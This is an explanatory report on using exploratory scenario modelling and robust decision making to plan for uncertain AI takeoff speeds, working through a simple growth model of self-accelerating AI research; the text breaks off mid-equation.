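# Exploratory Scenario Modelling of AI Takeoff Speed with Parameter Ranges

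## Takeoff speed, deep uncertainty and exploratory modelling

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating parts of AI research to far exceeding human experts. Estimates of its length range from days to decades. This matters for planning because a government could legislate as events unfold over ten years, but would have to rely on what it had already prepared if takeoff lasted three months. Exploratory scenario modelling lets planners compare policies without first settling on a forecast. An analyst gives each uncertain quantity in a model of AI progress a plausible range, runs the model many times across those ranges, and looks for policies that work in most runs and for the conditions under which they fail.

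### What counts as takeoff

Writers on takeoff measure it between different start and end points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, compares two well-known definitions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, and called takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth instead. He called takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards.

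The two measures can diverge. If a company keeps its best systems in-house, capability could advance rapidly for months while economic output barely changes. A figure for "takeoff speed" therefore means little unless the study states its start and end points.

The term "intelligence explosion" is narrower and means a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as years of advances squeezed into months or less. The acceleration could come from better and more plentiful chips, better software, or both. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and all the gain comes from better algorithms, data, code and research methods. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this form because AI systems are improving quickly at this kind of work, and because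 a company can use an improved system in its own research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

AI systems that can do research create a feedback loop in which they enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all of the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the returns to research stay at the levels that historical data suggest, and no other bottleneck appears, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

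The condition about bottlenecks matters a lot. Experiments need computing power, some research tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, and a large training run can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and report no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs.

### How far informed people disagree

On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next", the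 researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The milestones are not identical, so the ten years between 2030 and 2040 are only a rough measure of the gap. Still, both forecasters follow the field closely and have access to the same public record. Patel's estimate also moved by years within a single year, so a policy based on it in the spring would have needed replacing by the winter.

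Such dates reflect different views of how research works. Sarma and colleagues group the positions on speed into three. On the gradual view, AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, with visible effects at each stage before the next begins. On the rapid view, the feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks inside a laboratory, before outsiders see much. On the third view, bottlenecks persist, and a decade or more might pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that substantially surpasses people across nearly all domains, because algorithmic progress meets diminishing returns or because the obstacles lie in hardware, data or theory.

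More data would be of limited help. The most direct evidence would be the share of frontier AI research that AI systems carry out, but a rising share could mean either that progress is starting to accelerate or that companies now need more automation just to keep up the present pace. The companies also own the best records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

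### Deep uncertainty

Decision researchers call this condition deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses the term for cases where decision-makers cannot say, or cannot agree, which model best links actions to their results, or how probable the various futures are. Other writers add disagreement over which consequences matter and how much. A roll of a die is uncertain but not deeply so, since everyone knows the six outcomes and their odds. Under deep uncertainty, people can list plausible outcomes but sometimes cannot even rank them by likelihood.

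Takeoff speed meets both parts of the definition of deep uncertainty. Patel and Erdil illustrate the disagreement over likelihoods. There is also disagreement over models, including which equations to use. Researchers test software ideas with experiments that use computing power, and nobody has established whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow this way. If small experiments remain informative about large systems, the obstacle shrinks. A wider error bar on one number cannot represent this dispute, because the two sides would use different models.

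Policy analysts usually use models in a way that Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". They assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future, then recommend the action that suits it. This works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, the parties tend either to argue over the projection instead of the policy, or to agree on a projection and adopt a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that prediction-based advice under these conditions can undermine trust between experts and the public.

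An obvious objection is that we could collect people's probabilities, average them, and choose the policy with the best expected result. Anyone can state a probability for anything, and Erdil did state one. Anyone who acts also behaves as if they held one.

Robust decision making, the RAND method that this kind of modelling serves, uses probabilities, but only late in the analysis. The analyst first finds the conditions under which policy A is better than policy B, and then asks how likely those conditions would have to be to justify choosing A. Suppose, for illustration, that strict licensing of AI research beat a policy of waiting whenever the chance of an explosion before 2029 exceeded 10 percent. Erdil's 20 percent would then favour licensing, as would any higher figure, so two people could disagree about the forecast and still agree on the policy. If the threshold were 50 percent instead,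 the forecast would matter a great deal, and the participants would know that their disagreement about it was worth discussing.

### Predictive and exploratory models

The distinction between two uses of a model came out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s, RAND was building detailed computer simulations of military campaigns. Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The British task force needed weeks to sail south, and both sides' forces were known in advance, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

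In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished consolidative models from exploratory ones. A consolidative model combines all the known facts about a system and, once validated by tests, can be used in place of that system, as engineers do with models of bridges. An exploratory model maps assumptions to their consequences without giving any set of assumptions priority. It is the right tool when validation is impossible because data are missing, theories compete, or the future is open, and all three conditions apply to AI takeoff.

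A single run of an exploratory model supports only a conditional conclusion, such as how much AI progress would accelerate given particular values for the returns to research and the computing power that experiments need. Running the model many times becomes useful when analysts examine the runs together, for example to find which policy fails least often or what the failures have in common.

If 60 percent of the runs show a takeoff shorter than a year, that does not mean such a takeoff has a 60 percent chance of happening, because the share depends on how wide the analyst made each range and how the analyst sampled within it. Widening a range at the slow end, for example, lowers the share even though nothing in the world has changed.

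Exploratory models still have to be constrained by evidence. One early RAND application compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-emission technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts took each input's range from the economics literature. They required every run to reproduce the record of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and they allowed no new technology to spread faster than the fastest case on record. They then selected 1,611 of the remaining futures, as different from one another as possible, and projected emissions for the middle of the century still differed by up to a factor of ten. A takeoff modeller has less evidence to work with, because no takeoff has happened yet and only data from the run-up to one can constrain the model.

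### The steps of robust decision making

Robust decision making grew out of these debates. RAND researchers combined exploratory modelling with three older practices. Decision analysis contributed the comparison of options against explicit goals. Assumption-based planning, which RAND devised to help the US Army rethink its plans after the Cold War, contributed the search for assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved wrong. Scenario writing contributed the use of a few contrasting futures to help people think beyond the one they expect. The resulting method reverses the usual analysis by starting from a plan and looking for futures in which it would fail. Lempert and colleagues describe it as a cycle of four steps.

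1. The people who face the decision set out their goals, the options open to them and the uncertainties that could matter.
2. Analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times. Each run records how one policy performs under one set of assumptions.
3. Analysts and decision-makers search the results for what the failures have in common. The statistical version of this search goes by the name of scenario discovery.
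4. The participants weigh the options against each other, given what they now know about where each one fails, and either settle on a policy or return to the first step with a better one.

One example of the cycle comes from Southern California, where the Inland Empire Utilities Agency wrote a long-range plan in 2005 to raise its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, and social and economic conditions. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate, which happened in 120 cases.

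Those failures came from a combination of three of the six uncertain parameters: a drop in rainfall of 10 percent or more, a drop of 3 percent or more in the share of rain that reaches the aquifers, and larger-than-expected climate effects on imported water. Any one alone did little harm. An adaptive version of the plan, with the same first moves plus a check every five years, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra early investment in recycling and storage, which cut them to 25. Nobody had to agree on a climate forecast, and the agency won support for the plan even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

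The second example is the 2007 debate in Congress over whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Congress wanted to know whether the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that it would, but both had used a fixed assumption that, without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other parameters, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any level of compensation other than zero.

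Takeoff models can contain the same error. A modeller who cannot estimate how strongly computing power limits research may leave the limit out, which amounts to assuming that computing power does not limit research at all.

Both cases were easier than takeoff in one respect. The water agency knew how its aquifers worked and what failure would cost in dollars. Researchers studying takeoff have to justify their equations and their definition of failure before they can count anything.

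### The four-part frame

RAND analysts organise the first step with a framework called XLRM. X stands for the uncertain factors that the decision-maker cannot control, L for the policy options, or levers, R for the relationships in the model that connect actions and uncertainties to results, and M for the measures of outcome. The table sorts the material in Chan and colleagues' paper into these four categories. Chan and colleagues did not carry out a robust decision study, so the table shows what such a study could start from.

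| Part | What goes in it | Entries for a software intelligence explosion, after Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain factors (X) | Quantities outside the decision-maker's control | Returns to software research, r (central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI); growth in the computing power that experiments need; supply of useful training data; research tasks that resist automation; length of training runs (three months or more for some) |
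| Policy options (L) | Actions the decision-maker can take | Mandatory reporting on the automation of AI research; access for independent evaluators; means to steer or constrain an explosion; preparation of society for its effects |
| Model relations (R) | Equations or rules that link X and L to M | Better AI enlarges the research workforce, which improves AI further; scarce computing power, scarce data, unautomated tasks and slow processes hold the loop back |
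| Outcome measures (M) | Results the decision-maker cares about | Time from full automation until progress runs at ten times today's pace; time left to prepare; human oversight of AI systems; survival of checks on power within and between states |

The parameter r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress can speed itself up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

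The frame still needs work, because r is the only uncertain factor with a range of estimates. For the others, there is at best an expected direction of effect and a reason for concern. Policy options are even harder to specify, because each one has to change something in the model. A reporting requirement, for example, doesn't slow the loop by itself. It matters only if somebody reads the reports and acts on them, so the model needs a rule for when they act and what they do.

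Whether a factor is classed as a policy option or an uncertainty also depends on who is making the decision. How a company divides its chips between experiments and other uses is a policy option for the company, but an uncertainty for a government without authority over that choice.

### Narratives, hand-built scenarios and forecasts

Most published work on AI futures uses other methods, and each of them does something better than a large set of model runs.

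A single narrative can follow one chain of events closely. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, traces one path from then-current AI through automated research to rapid gains. Readers can check each step against what companies and governments would plausibly do, and notice if a step is missing. A minister could not do this with a table of a thousand model runs. But a single narrative cannot show whether a policy would still work if events went differently.

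The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a small set of AI scenarios by hand between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 candidate parameters and kept nine, choosing ones that mattered for decisions and were as causally independent as possible. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions gave 512 combinations. The team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these using comments from 20 experts. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research brings fast or gradual progress and whether one actor or several lead development.

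This approach can include treaties, arms races and public anger, for which nobody has trustworthy equations, but the modellers must use their judgement to choose what to leave out. CFG considered "discontinuous take-off" as a parameter, meaning that a leading developer goes from 50 percent automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It dropped this from the core list because its main effect was to raise the chance of misaligned AI. That removes the variable of interest for a study of speed, so readers of the five scenarios cannot find out whether a policy that works in a two-year takeoff also works in a two-month one. CFG also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It said it did so because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because such futures were unlikely.

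CFG wrote its scenarios first and then chose numbers to fit them. For example, the size of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the scenario where progress stalls and 3.5-fold a year in the takeoff scenario. An exploratory modeller instead runs the model first and derives the scenarios from the results.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, considered far more combinations. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as timeline, race dynamics and speed of transition, each with three or four possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Researchers and analysts then rated the conditions in a survey, with 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey call this "exploratory scenario modeling", a different method from running a quantitative model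 repeatedly. Fast takeoff received the highest impact rating of all, 88 out of 100, and a likelihood rating of 45. Two versions of moderate takeoff each received 55 for likelihood, and slow takeoff received 33.

Those four likelihoods add up to 188 because respondents rated every condition separately. The 45 is therefore a score for how plausible fast takeoff seemed on its own, not a 45 percent chance. Kilian and colleagues average the ratings for pairs of conditions and cluster the results to show which conditions experts associate with each other, but the method doesn't model how one condition affects another. For example, it doesn't calculate how much less time a regulator would have in a faster takeoff, so it cannot test a policy. Its strength is that it covers a broad range of uncertain factors with little effort before anybody builds a model, including ones that modellers tend to forget.

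Unlike the other methods, a probability forecast can be scored against what actually happens. It also lets planners weigh an unlikely disaster against a likely nuisance, which they can't do with a list of possible futures that has no probabilities attached. But the available estimates are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. When the same researchers were asked about the "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116. Changing the wording and target of the question therefore moved the estimate by 69 years, a wider range than most policy choices could accommodate.

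Exploratory modelling is better than all of these methods at finding combinations of conditions that defeat a policy and that nobody had thought to write down. The California water plan failed only when three things went wrong together, so a planner who tested them one at a time would have missed the failure. But the method needs a model, and it can explore only what the model contains. CFG can describe political shocks in a paragraph, but a model has to represent them as a crude switch or leave them out. In practice, a survey or a scenario exercise suggests the factors, the model finds the dangerous combinations, and a narrative makes one of them vivid enough to act on.

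### What is missing in 2026

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND team directed, checked and revised it. The team says the review is not systematic, so a study's absence from it is only weak evidence that the study does not exist. The team's main criticism, that a few forecasting models shape expectations and hardly anyone checks them, is still easy to confirm.

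Each of these models is usually built by a single team or individual, and outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The review's main example for takeoff is Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI gradually takes over research tasks and so speeds up its own development. The model's output depends mostly on the rate and ceiling of that automation, both of which are highly uncertain. Sarma and colleagues want independent replication, competing models with different structures, and a shared record of each model's assumptions. They also find that forecasts are seldom linked to decisions. An official who is told that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given action would change it. They suggest exploratory scenario modelling and assumption-based planning as supplements, but only in one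 line of the section on how AI spreads through the economy.

They sort policies by how much each depends on timing. They consider technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination worth having on any timeline, but think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. The sorting is sensible, but it rests on judgement alone. They did not use a model to test whether the supposedly safe investments would also help in a takeoff of a few months, and they concede that many preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines.

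A project proposal that circulated in 2026 aims to fill this gap. Its author had seen many AI scenarios and probability forecasts, but no computational exploratory modelling for AI governance (RAND's simulation studies of AI and the economy are a partial exception). The plan is to build an open-source model on existing exploratory modelling software, use it to generate tens of thousands of scenarios, and let policy organisations adapt it to test their own strategies. A more ambitious version adds a consultancy to adapt the model for them. The project also covers questions beyond takeoff speed, such as what a think tank should have ready if China blockades Taiwan.

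The proposal lists three problems that could make it fail. Think tanks may have no staff time for a new method. Adaptive planning depends on seeing warning signs early, but these may come too late to use because companies and governments keep the relevant facts secret for as long as they can. And if organisations all build on the same base model and it omits something important, they will all be unprepared for the same thing. At present they plan separately and make different mistakes, so when one is unprepared another may be ready.

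## A small model of AI research that speeds itself up

A base model of takeoff can start as a single equation, which can produce a takeoff that accelerates, holds a steady pace or fades. Several published models have this equation at their core. It covers the period after AI has taken over all of the research, with the stock of chips held fixed. The earlier years, when people still do some of the tasks, need a model with more parts.

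### Effort and used-up ideas

The equation comes from the economics of growth. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster than one with fewer. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and changed one of the models to fit. In the new version, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. For software, the law reads:

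dS/dt = a · E^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given chip can do, scaled so that S is 1 at the start. The left-hand side is how much S rises per month. E is research effort, measured in researchers, and a is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases when more researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

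The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas run out (the "fishing out" effect). Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as much research as the doubling before it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

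If the number of researchers stays the same, growth fades, since each doubling needs more work than the last and the workforce is no larger. Steady growth needs a growing workforce. Suppose effort grows by n percent a year. In the long run S then grows by λn/β percent a year, the rate at which the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. Cumulative research grows by n percent a year too, so each time it doubles, S doubles λ/β times. This ratio is the returns to software research:

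r = λ/β

### Software that supplies its own researchers

In Jones's economy, the researchers come from population growth, which research doesn't control, whereas in automated AI research they come from the software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes AI labour E as the product of the stock of chips C and the efficiency S of the software that runs on them, E = C · S.

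According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate around ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. If software efficiency then doubled, the same chips could run a workforce of 40 million.

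Putting C · S in place of E gives dS/dt = a · C^λ · S^(1+λ−β). The chips are fixed, so a · C^λ is a constant, which can be called g. With ε (epsilon) for λ − β, the law becomes:

dS/dt = g · S^(1+ε)

Here g is the growth rate at the start, when S is 1. The growth rate at any point is g · S^ε, so it rises by roughly ε percent for each 1 percent improvement in software. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is negative, growth slows as software improves.

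Treating better software as equivalent to more researchers is most reliable when the improvement lowers the cost of running an AI model. It is less reliable when the improvement makes AI models smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportional relationship in both cases but call it potentially questionable in the second. Ord points out that a model of AI research based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion" more than an explosion of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to become more intelligent. That is reasonable if existing systems can do every part of the research, but if some part needs more talent than they have, running more of them may not help.

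### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Suppose software efficiency has just doubled. The workforce has also doubled, so research gets done 2^λ times as fast. But the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research, so it takes 2^β/2^λ = 2^(−ε) times as long as the last one.

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, this factor is below 1, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer. The feedback loop still exists in that case, because every improvement adds researchers, but they don't keep up with the growing difficulty of the work. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion in this model.

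The threshold does not depend on progress being smooth. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled progress as separate ideas that arrive at random, each improving the software by some factor. In their model, a runaway was still certain with r above 1 and impossible with r at 1 or below, but its date was random.

Other papers write the same condition in different notation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ for 1 − β, so their condition is φ + λ > 1. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold for r is also 1, but other values differ. With λ = 1, for example, returns of 2 as defined here correspond to r = 1.5. It is therefore easy to copy a value from one paper into another's equation by mistake.

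### A worked example

Assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ = 1. Then β = 1/r and ε = 1 − 1/r.

At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the second takes 0.89, the third 0.79 and the fourth 0.71. These times shrink fast enough for the infinite series to have a finite sum, so the entire runaway takes 1/(1 − 0.89), or about 9.2 units using the unrounded ratio.

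At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into 3.4 times the length of the first. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the total time grows without limit.

The table converts this into months, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use that figure for recent software progress in training efficiency.

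| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for the whole runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 21 months | 111 months | No runaway |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 45 months | No runaway |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 28 months | 41 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 6 days | 14.9 months | 15.4 months |

A thousandfold gain takes more than nine years at r = 0.8 and less than two and a half years at r = 1.2. But the first three doublings take 16 months at r = 0.8 and 12 months at r = 1.2, a difference that noisy data could easily hide.

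Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three subfields instead of assuming λ = 1. They get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months, hence their figure of a year and a half.

The λ of 1.40 may be too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, as if researchers hindered each other less as their number grew. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. If r stays at 1.39 and λ drops to 1, ε falls to 0.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. So r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how sharply.

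The time the equation takes to reach infinity also depends on how "doubling time" is defined. Li and colleagues work through an example with the same ε of 0.39. If software starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant, the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, it reaches infinity after 19 months. The first version is a little faster because growth speeds up during the first doubling, which therefore takes less than 4.5 months.

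### The infinity and the ceiling

Software efficiency becomes infinite in month 19 of the model, which is not a realistic forecast. The equation produces this result by fitting infinitely many doublings into a finite time, so the later ones must be extremely short. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the thirtieth doubling would take under nine minutes. In that time, researchers would have to find, test and deploy an improvement that doubles the efficiency of all their software.

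People have taken such a curve too literally before. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this family to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The curve described a long stretch of history quite well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper.

Ord gives a reason why progress would not become infinite by a finite date, even if software could improve forever. The equation lets each improvement speed up research at once, but a real feedback loop takes time. One loop may take seconds for a change to the tools around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a new generation of chipmaking machines. Ord calls the duration of one loop the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of loops fit before any given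 date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Li and colleagues find the same for a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research.

The evidence for the law itself is also limited. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked models of this type against growth of a few percent a year. The growth rates in the table are far higher. The equation may fit a long stretch of takeoff well, but readers cannot tell from the equation itself where it stops fitting.

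The simplest repair is a ceiling on efficiency. Software on a given set of chips can improve only so far, and Ord lists several points where it might stop: the limits of neural networks as a method, of the available training data, or of the AI that starts the process. If K is the highest value that S can reach, one way to include it is:

dS/dt = g · S^(1+ε) · (1 − S/K)

While S is far below K, the last factor is close to 1 and has little effect. As S approaches K, the factor falls towards zero and growth stops. If ε is above zero, growth speeds up, peaks and then falls towards zero. With λ still at 1, the peak comes when S is one seventh of K for r = 1.2, and one third of K for r = 2.

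This makes the room for improvement as important as r. If software can improve a thousandfold, growth peaks at only twice its starting rate when r = 1.2, which most people would not call an explosion, and at 12 times its starting rate when r = 2. If software can improve a millionfold, the peaks are 6 times and 385 times the starting rate. Knowing only that r is above 1 is therefore not enough to tell whether the acceleration would be modest or overwhelming.

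A minimum generation time slows growth differently than a ceiling does. On the path Ord finds plausible, each loop multiplies software by a constant factor. Growth speeds up while AI is shortening the loop, then becomes a fast but steady exponential once the loop reaches its minimum length. It slows only when software nears its ceiling. A model with only a ceiling lacks this steady middle phase, so it may put the fastest growth at the wrong time.

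### What to record from each run

Each run of the model produces a whole curve, and a study has to boil it down to a few numbers. Four are useful:

- whether growth accelerates
- the number of months between two named milestones
- the total gain before the plateau
- the peak speed

Tadepalli uses a strict version of the acceleration test. An explosion occurs only if every 1% gain in technology raises the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however far technology advances. This rules out a brief spurt, but it also rules out every run with a ceiling, since growth in those runs always stops eventually. A study with a ceiling needs a test with a finite threshold, such as whether growth ever reaches ten times today's pace.

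A takeoff can be fast by one of the four measures and slow by another. The table compares three runs of the model with a ceiling, all with λ = 1. Today's pace means a growth rate that would double software every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The second run begins at eight times that pace, as might happen if millions of AI researchers started work at once.

| | Modest returns, high ceiling | Fast start, weak returns | Strong returns, low ceiling |
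|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Starting pace (today = 1) | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Ceiling on total gain | 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Does growth accelerate? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Months to a 32-fold gain | 17 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Months to a 100,000-fold gain | 33 | 56 | Never |
| Peak pace (today = 1) | 6.2 | 8 | 3.8 |

The run with weak returns never accelerates, so by the first measure it has no explosion. It still reaches a 32-fold gain in less than half the time either other run takes, and it has the highest peak speed. The run with modest returns later overtakes it and reaches a 100,000-fold gain almost two years before it does. The run with the highest r stops at a hundredfold gain.

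Which measure to use depends on the policy. For a regulator who needs six months to review a new system, the relevant measure is the time to the first dangerous milestone, and the worst case is the fast start with weak returns. Peak speed is more relevant to the concern that one company will pull away from its rivals. At eight times today's pace, a four-month lag equals 32 months of progress at today's rate. The total gain matters most for how capable the final systems will be, and the speed hardly matters.

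Speed also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. "Peak speed" in the table is measured in doublings of efficiency, and a different measure of AI progress could put the peak somewhere else or remove it.

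### A published model of this kind

Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled the same feedback loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and ran the model many times. Their simulation starts when AI can fully automate AI research, and chips stay fixed from then on.

Three parameters drive their results: r, the distance to the limits of software, and the initial speed-up. In their model, the returns to research get worse as software approaches its limits. The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when the automated researchers first start work. The calculation by Chan and colleagues leaves out this speed-up and starts at today's pace, which assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI systems makes no immediate difference. That is a cautious assumption, and the run with a fast start shows how much can depend on it.

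Davidson and Houlden gave each parameter a range and sampled it uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 4 and 8. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32 and r from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58 percent of draws for r are above 1. If the range for r started at 0.2, about 44 percent would be.

They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means what chips and software together have recently delivered in a year, and they assume that software accounts for half of it. Software alone would therefore have to advance at six times its recent pace to deliver three years of progress in one, and at twenty times to deliver ten.

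These percentages reflect the two researchers' judgement, since they chose the ranges to match their beliefs. An exploratory study can use their model without adopting the 60 percent figure.

The range for the limits of software is the weakest of the three. Davidson set it by interviewing people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then having others review the results. In a reply to readers' comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he granted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on dramatic explosions. In the small model with a ceiling, raising the ceiling by a factor of a million makes the peak speed about ten times as high at r = 1.2 and a thousand times as high at r = 2. At r = 0.8 the peak speed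 doesn't change, because growth is fastest at the start.

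## Other model structures and how far they change the answer

Davidson and Houlden varied three numbers in their simulation but used the same equations in every run. The spread of their results therefore reflects uncertainty about those numbers but not about the equations, which researchers also disagree about. Modellers call uncertainty about the equations structural uncertainty, and more runs do not reduce it. If a model has no term for experiments, for example, none of its runs can show experiments holding back progress.

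Even the one-equation model has a hidden assumption of this kind, that the speed of progress depends on a power of S. Ord shows that this assumption limits growth to three outcomes. Whatever the value of ε, growth either fades, stays exponential or reaches infinity by a finite date. If the speed of progress depends on S · log S instead, software outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. Each thousandfold gain in software then adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas with a power of S and ε at 0.39 it multiplies the rate by about 15.

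The logarithm could arise if every automated researcher benefits slightly from the work of all the others. Ord thinks this would happen only under narrow conditions, since duplicated work or depleted ideas would easily prevent it. Still, no range for ε, however wide, includes this case.

Other published models depart further from the one-equation model. They make different assumptions about whether people still do part of the work, which skills matter, where the chips come from and how many laboratories take part.

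### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The one-equation model begins when AI does all of the research, and it treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and splits AI progress into capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

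No task can fully stand in for another. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, so scarce work on some tasks holds back the whole. For σ = 0.5, a value chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, total research effort R is given by:

1/R = α²/X + (1 − α)²/L

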